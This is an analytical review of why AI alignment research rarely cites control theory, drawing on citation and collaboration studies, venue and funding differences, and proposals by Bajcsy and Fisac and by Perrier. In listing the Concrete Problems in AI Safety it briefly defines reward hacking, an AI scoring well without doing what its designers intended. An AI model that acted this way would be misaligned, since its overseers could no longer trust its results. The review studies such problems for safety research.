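Perrier (2025) complains in *Out of Control* that formal control theory is often "implicit or absent" in AI alignment research. This is plausible, but there appears to be no published count of citations between the two fields. The closest studies instead measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that deals with harms such as bias and unfairness.

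### The nearest measurements

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They had a language model check the matches and kept 6,442 papers. About 83% of collaborations on these papers were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within the same group rose to 91%.

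The camps are less separate than they appear from these figures. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit a two-way split, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each of these authors to the side they leaned towards.

Roytburg and Miller's study provides little evidence about control theory, because none of its twelve conferences is a control conference. It also measures co-authorship, and two researchers can cite each other for years without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller chose this measure because they consider citations a noisy signal. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers, also uses co-authorship, partly because a citation may express approval or disagreement.

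*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used the language model GPT-6 Luna to read 3,536 papers on safety or ethics and score how far each one engaged with the other field. By its criteria, 95.4% were disengaged. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because most papers ignore most other fields, and a paper on the inner workings of neural networks has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. A useful measurement for control theory would therefore compare how often alignment researchers cite it with how often they cite fields such as game theory or statistics.

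Control theory and neural network research were once closer. *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure* (2007) grouped scientific journals by following citations between them, and control theory formed its own group. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* was third on that group's list, after two control journals.

### A count in five papers

A small count can at least show how papers in one field cite work when they draw on the other. The count is the number of distinct works a paper cites in the passage where it uses or discusses the other field's ideas.

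| Paper | Written from | Works cited in that passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Alignment | 0 on control theory, for either the KL penalty or the controller that adjusts it |
| *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching* (2022) | Alignment | At least 1 on control theory, by Kappen and colleagues |
| Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) | Control | 21 on AI safety methods, and 21 on safety filters in the matching passage on control |
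| Perrier (2025) | Both | 29 on alignment and related topics, 11 on control methods |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues (2026) | Control | 5 on alignment, of which 3 already apply control theory to language models |

In this sample, papers written from a control perspective cite more alignment work than papers written from an alignment perspective cite control work. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because a control theorist who writes about chatbots has to cite work on chatbots, while an alignment researcher can use a feedback rule or a multiplier without knowing where it came from.

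Five papers can't establish how often either field cites the other, or whether the rate is changing. All five were chosen because they connect the two fields, so the count leaves out the many papers in each field that may cite nothing from the other. Counting by passage also misses references elsewhere in the same paper.

Ziegler and colleagues cite no control theory directly, but they drew on it through the work of Jaques and colleagues, which does cite it. Constrained decision processes also reached alignment researchers indirectly, through reinforcement learning. A count of direct citations would understate this kind of influence.

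Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) write in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that a significant gap persists between reinforcement learning and control, although both grew out of dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working backwards from its later steps. An alignment researcher who learned the subject through reinforcement learning is therefore two steps away from control theory.

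The five works in the 2026 review by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues are a small part of its bibliography of at least 119. The first covers RLHF, which the review describes as a feedback loop in which the language model is the *plant*, the engineering term for the system under control, and the reward model supplies the feedback signal. Three others are CBF-LLM, a barrier theorem by the review's own authors, and a method that steers a model away from toxic text while changing its path through its internal states as little as possible. The fifth combines several goals while the model writes, and the review compares it to a controller with an adjustable gain.

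These descriptions help control engineers orient themselves in alignment research. But calling RLHF a feedback loop adds no guarantees and would teach an alignment researcher little about RLHF.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The best-known early attempt to turn worries about advanced AI into ordinary technical problems was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016). In 2020, a blog post by Francis Rhys Ward, University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), was already calling it a "seminal overview". Roytburg and Miller list its five problems:

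1. **Negative side effects:** the system does damage that its objective doesn't mention.
2. **Reward hacking:** it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
3. **Scalable oversight:** people can check only a small part of what it does.
4. **Safe exploration:** it has to learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous.
5. **Distributional shift:** it meets situations unlike those in its training.

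"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five problems, two of which would be familiar to a control theorist: safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and Safety Gym both addressed safe exploration, and robust control deals with systems that differ from their models. The other three problems (side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight) mostly concern an objective that is wrong or impractical to check, and control theory has much less to offer there.

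Dario Amodei, the first author, later co-wrote two 2019 papers discussed earlier, the Safety Gym paper and the GPT-2 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The GPT-2 paper cites no work on constrained decision processes, although its controller closely resembles a Lagrange multiplier and both Altman's textbook and CPO were available by then. Evidently a shared co-author and a shared employer, OpenAI, were not enough to produce a citation.

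### The people in between

Much of the movement of ideas described so far came from individuals who changed subject and took their tools with them.

| Researcher | Earlier work on control or safe reinforcement learning | Work on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | CPO, Safety Gym, PID multipliers | Rule-based rewards |
| Somil Bansal | Reachability tutorial, DeepReach | BRT-Align |
| Jaime Fisac | Reachability through reinforcement learning, review of safety filters | *Human-AI Safety*, ReGuard |
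| Paulo Tabuada | Control barrier functions | *Taming AI Bots*, the barrier theorem for transformers |
| Wei Xiao | High-order barrier functions | BarrierSteer |

Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University and Fisac of Princeton co-wrote *Human-AI Safety*, and both worked on ReGuard. Yaodong Yang co-wrote Safe RLHF and its successor for images, and Andreas Krause co-wrote SaP. The methods in these last three papers start from constrained decision processes, so they connect alignment with safe reinforcement learning more than with control engineering.

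Everyone in the table started with control or reinforcement learning and moved to language models. The table can't show that movement between the fields goes only one way, because it includes only people whose methods moved from control to language models. It does suggest that a few people matter a great deal, as Roytburg and Miller found for safety and ethics.

Different funding sources may also keep the groups apart. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors, many with ties to the effective altruism movement. The largest donor it names, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The review by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, by contrast,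 acknowledges public science funders in the United States, Spain, the European Union and Canada. This is consistent with two separate funding systems, but a single acknowledgements section is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that funding affects whom researchers cite.

### Different words, and two meanings of "control"

Even reinforcement learning and control, which study nearly the same problem, describe it differently. Vernade and colleagues list some of the differences. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, while control minimises cost. Reinforcement learning writes the next state as a random draw from a distribution, while control writes it as a known or unknown function plus a disturbance. An endless task is "continuing" in reinforcement learning and "continuous" in control. In reinforcement learning, "continuous" usually means that states or actions can take any value in a range.

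The word "control" causes more trouble, because in AI safety it often refers to safeguards against untrustworthy models. The first four works in Perrier's bibliography are about control in this sense, while the ninth is a textbook on optimal control theory. A search for "AI control" would turn up plenty of papers that don't use control theory.

In their work on the KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues called their own device a controller but cited no control theory. Differences in vocabulary can't explain the missing citations in this case, although they can keep people from finding a literature they don't know exists.

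### Venues and pace

The fields publish in different places. Control theorists' main meeting is the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, where Schoellig and colleagues counted 182 papers in invited sessions on learning-based control over ten years. Roytburg and Miller found 1,871 papers on safety or ethics in 2024 alone, at conferences that control theorists don't run. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts.

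Slow publication is part of the reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at machine learning conferences, they usually answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

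Separate venues probably slow the exchange of new results, but they don't explain why alignment researchers neglect old ones. These researchers could easily miss a control paper from last spring. They have less excuse for overlooking Altman's 1999 textbook or Todorov's 2009 paper, which were available long before anyone fine-tuned GPT-2. The newer control papers can also be found outside engineering journals. BarrierSteer has a page on the website of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and its rival RBCBF appeared at another, ICML.

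### Proofs and benchmarks

Vernade and colleagues trace the difference in standards to where each field runs its experiments. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where an agent can fail millions of times without harm, and its researchers measure success by scores on standard benchmarks. Control developed around physical machines, where even one failure may be unacceptable, so a valuable contribution usually needs a mathematical guarantee. Control theorists even rank stability above optimal performance, because a controller that is optimal on paper may fail when the machine differs slightly from its model.

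Each field's standard of evidence makes the other's work hard to use. The barrier theorem for transformers was published without an experiment, so a developer choosing between safety methods had no measured results to compare. Control papers also seldom come with software. Of the 182 papers Schoellig and colleagues counted, only 38 (21%) released their code. A control theorist, in turn, may see a table of attack success rates as no evidence about the next attack.

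This explanation fits the older theory better than it fits recent work. The control researchers who moved to language models largely adopted the standards of machine learning. BRT-Align and BarrierSteer, for example, both report benchmark comparisons with other methods. Schoellig and colleagues now want control researchers to build shared benchmarks and release more code, partly to help other communities use their work. If differing standards were the main obstacle, alignment researchers should start citing these newer papers more, but it is too early to tell whether that is happening.

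### Access to large models

According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Krueger says that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on such models. Control theorists may find it even harder to work on them from outside, because barrier filters and reachability monitors need a model's hidden states, which someone who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot can't see.

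Nobody has shown the control-theoretic methods working on a model of the relevant size. This could explain why the companies haven't adopted them, but not why the two fields rarely cite each other. Control researchers have run their experiments on open models such as Llama and Qwen, and citing a textbook takes no computing power. *What holds AI safety together?* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more insular in their collaborations than universities and non-profits, but that insularity would affect their ties to every outside field, not just control theory.

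### Who supplies the goal

A more substantial explanation is that the two fields start from different points. Control theory usually takes the goal as given. In the standard problem that Vernade and colleagues describe, the designer chooses a target state and a penalty for deviating from it, and the theory provides a way to find a controller. Adaptive control, the branch that deals with systems whose dynamics are unknown, still takes the goal as given. In its classic form, the designer supplies a *reference model* that behaves exactly as the real system should, and the controller adjusts itself until the real system matches the model.

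A reference model, which describes how a system should behave, is a short equation for a robot's knee joint, but nobody has one for a chatbot. Ward writes in a post for the University of York that it is probably impossible to put everything people care about into an objective, and he describes the alignment problem as getting machines to want what people want them to do. He contrasts this with safety engineering, which sets requirements and gathers evidence that a system meets them. An alignment researcher who turned to control theory for help getting machines to want what people want would mostly find tools for setting requirements and showing that a system meets them.

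The two fields' methods partly overlap. Engineers also learn goals from examples. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from what an expert does, and Schoellig and colleagues treat it as part of learning-based control. They also describe recent work on robots that should respect common sense, which nobody can write down as a distance. In alignment, Safe RLHF learned its cost from human labels, then used standard methods to keep that cost within a limit.

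Still, this explanation fits the pattern of borrowing better than the others. Alignment researchers adopted penalties and multipliers, which work with any score a network can learn. They made much less use of reachability and barrier functions, which need a boundary between safe and unsafe states. This also explains why control engineers who work with language models so often study problems other than alignment. The survey by Du and Chan, for example, covers systems such as power grids, vehicles and teams of robots, where engineers already know how to define safety. Of the eight earlier surveys they compare with their own, only one covers language models and control theory in general. Most of the rest are about particular uses, such as driving, communication networks and power systems.

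### Is the neglect justified?

Perhaps alignment researchers cite little control theory because it can prove little about text. The assumptions that allow proofs about a car mostly fail for a conversation, as earlier sections showed. Some advocates of control theory concede part of this. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) says that control methods are hard to transfer directly to AI in general because they depend on explicit mathematical descriptions of a system. It adds that cruder safeguards, such as replacing an AI with a traditional system when a threshold is crossed, transfer more easily but limit what the AI can do.

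On one view, a paper on RLHF would cite reachability analysis only as a courtesy, because a theorem about aircraft doesn't help a researcher find out whether a chatbot will help with a bioweapon.

Language model researchers can fairly ignore control theory's strongest theorems, but they have less reason to ignore its work on how adjustable penalties fail. The warnings by Stooke and colleagues about overshooting multipliers, and by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues about relying on the last policy from training, don't depend on what the policy controls, so they apply to language models too. Anyone who trains a chatbot with a changing multiplier and then deploys the final weights has a practical reason to know them.

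A developer who is about to make the same mistake can also use negative results of this kind without known dynamics or an agreed definition of harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields which work side by side without engaging with each other tend to rediscover each other's concepts. The controller for the KL penalty looks like a small example, though it seems to have done no harm.

### Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal

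Two papers argue at length for joining the fields. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that each field has what the other lacks. Control theory can analyse how a machine's actions and a person's reactions lead to danger over many steps, but its models of people are crude. If engineers assume that a person might do anything, the machine becomes too cautious to be useful. Generative AI has learned far richer models from enormous amounts of data, but it lacks a mature way to analyse the feedback loop between a system and its users.

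Bajcsy and Fisac propose that the two fields exchange these strengths. Language models would simulate users, so that engineers could work out which reactions a safety proof has to cover. Control theory would link detecting danger to a plan for avoiding it. They point out that detecting an unsafe input isn't enough, and that the response should account for where the whole interaction is heading.

A simulator that learns what people usually do can miss the rare reactions that a worst-case proof must cover. If one user in 100,000 reacts to medical advice by taking ten times the dose, a thousand simulated conversations have only a 1% chance of including that reaction, even if the simulator reproduces its frequency perfectly. Bajcsy and Fisac recognise this difficulty and call for "appropriate pessimism" in such models, but they do not say how much pessimism is appropriate.

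The second half is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a proof. A system that notices danger should also have something safe to do next, even if no one can guarantee it will work. ReGuard, which Bajcsy and Fisac helped build a year later, supports this because it outperformed a classifier that could only stop the car. This evidence comes from tasks with clear physical or financial failures, so it doesn't yet extend to ordinary conversation.

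### Perrier's proposal

Perrier goes further and wants formal control theory to be central to alignment. He argues that alignment research consists largely of observations about particular models, which makes the results hard to generalise, and that it lacks a shared account of how different safeguards interact. To address the second problem, he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and model outputs up to government policy. Each layer has its own measurements and means of intervention, and a change in one affects the others.

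He illustrates the first with a toy model of training. The state w is the list of the model's weights, the input u is the update that the training algorithm makes, and the output y is a safety score such as toxicity:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ  and  yₜ = c·wₜ + vₜ

Here ξ and v are random noise, and c is a known list of how much each weight contributes to the score. Control theory has an exact solution for systems like this if the penalty is quadratic. With a single weight and equal penalties on error and effort, the best controller removes about 62% of the remaining error at every step.

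The example shows how much the mathematics assumes. Perrier's first controller measures error as the distance from w*, the weights of the model the developers want, but developers who had those weights could load them and would not need the controller. A combined version replaces w* with a target for the safety score. It requires the score to be a weighted sum of the model's weights, but the toxicity of a reply does not depend on billions of weights in such a simple way. This version also estimates the model's weights with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, although the developers could read the weights from a file.

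Perrier answers several objections in advance, including that language models are too complex for control theory. He replies that control theory has tools for uncertain and high-dimensional systems, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. This is true when someone has bounded the system's uncertainty, but nobody has done this for the harm a text does.

Another objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that a system given a precise objective tends to exploit the objective's flaws. Perrier rightly says that this applies to every method based on optimisation. His reply removes a reason to prefer the alternatives, but doesn't give one to prefer control theory. He adds that robust methods can plan for the worst case, though using them also requires knowing how wrong the objective could be.

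His reply to researchers who favour experiment over theory is more modest and easier to accept. He says that control theory can guide the design of practical safeguards even without a perfect model, and he doesn't want it to replace testing and human feedback. Much of the work on text, including BarrierSteer, already uses control theory this way.

An alignment researcher could reasonably want stronger evidence before learning a new branch of mathematics. The most persuasive evidence would be a comparison in which using control theory, with everything else held the same, made a deployed model's safeguard work better. The experiment that varied BarrierSteer's steering rule while keeping its learned barriers comes closest, but it used small open models. The papers by Bajcsy and Fisac and by Perrier set out research programmes and report no such comparison.
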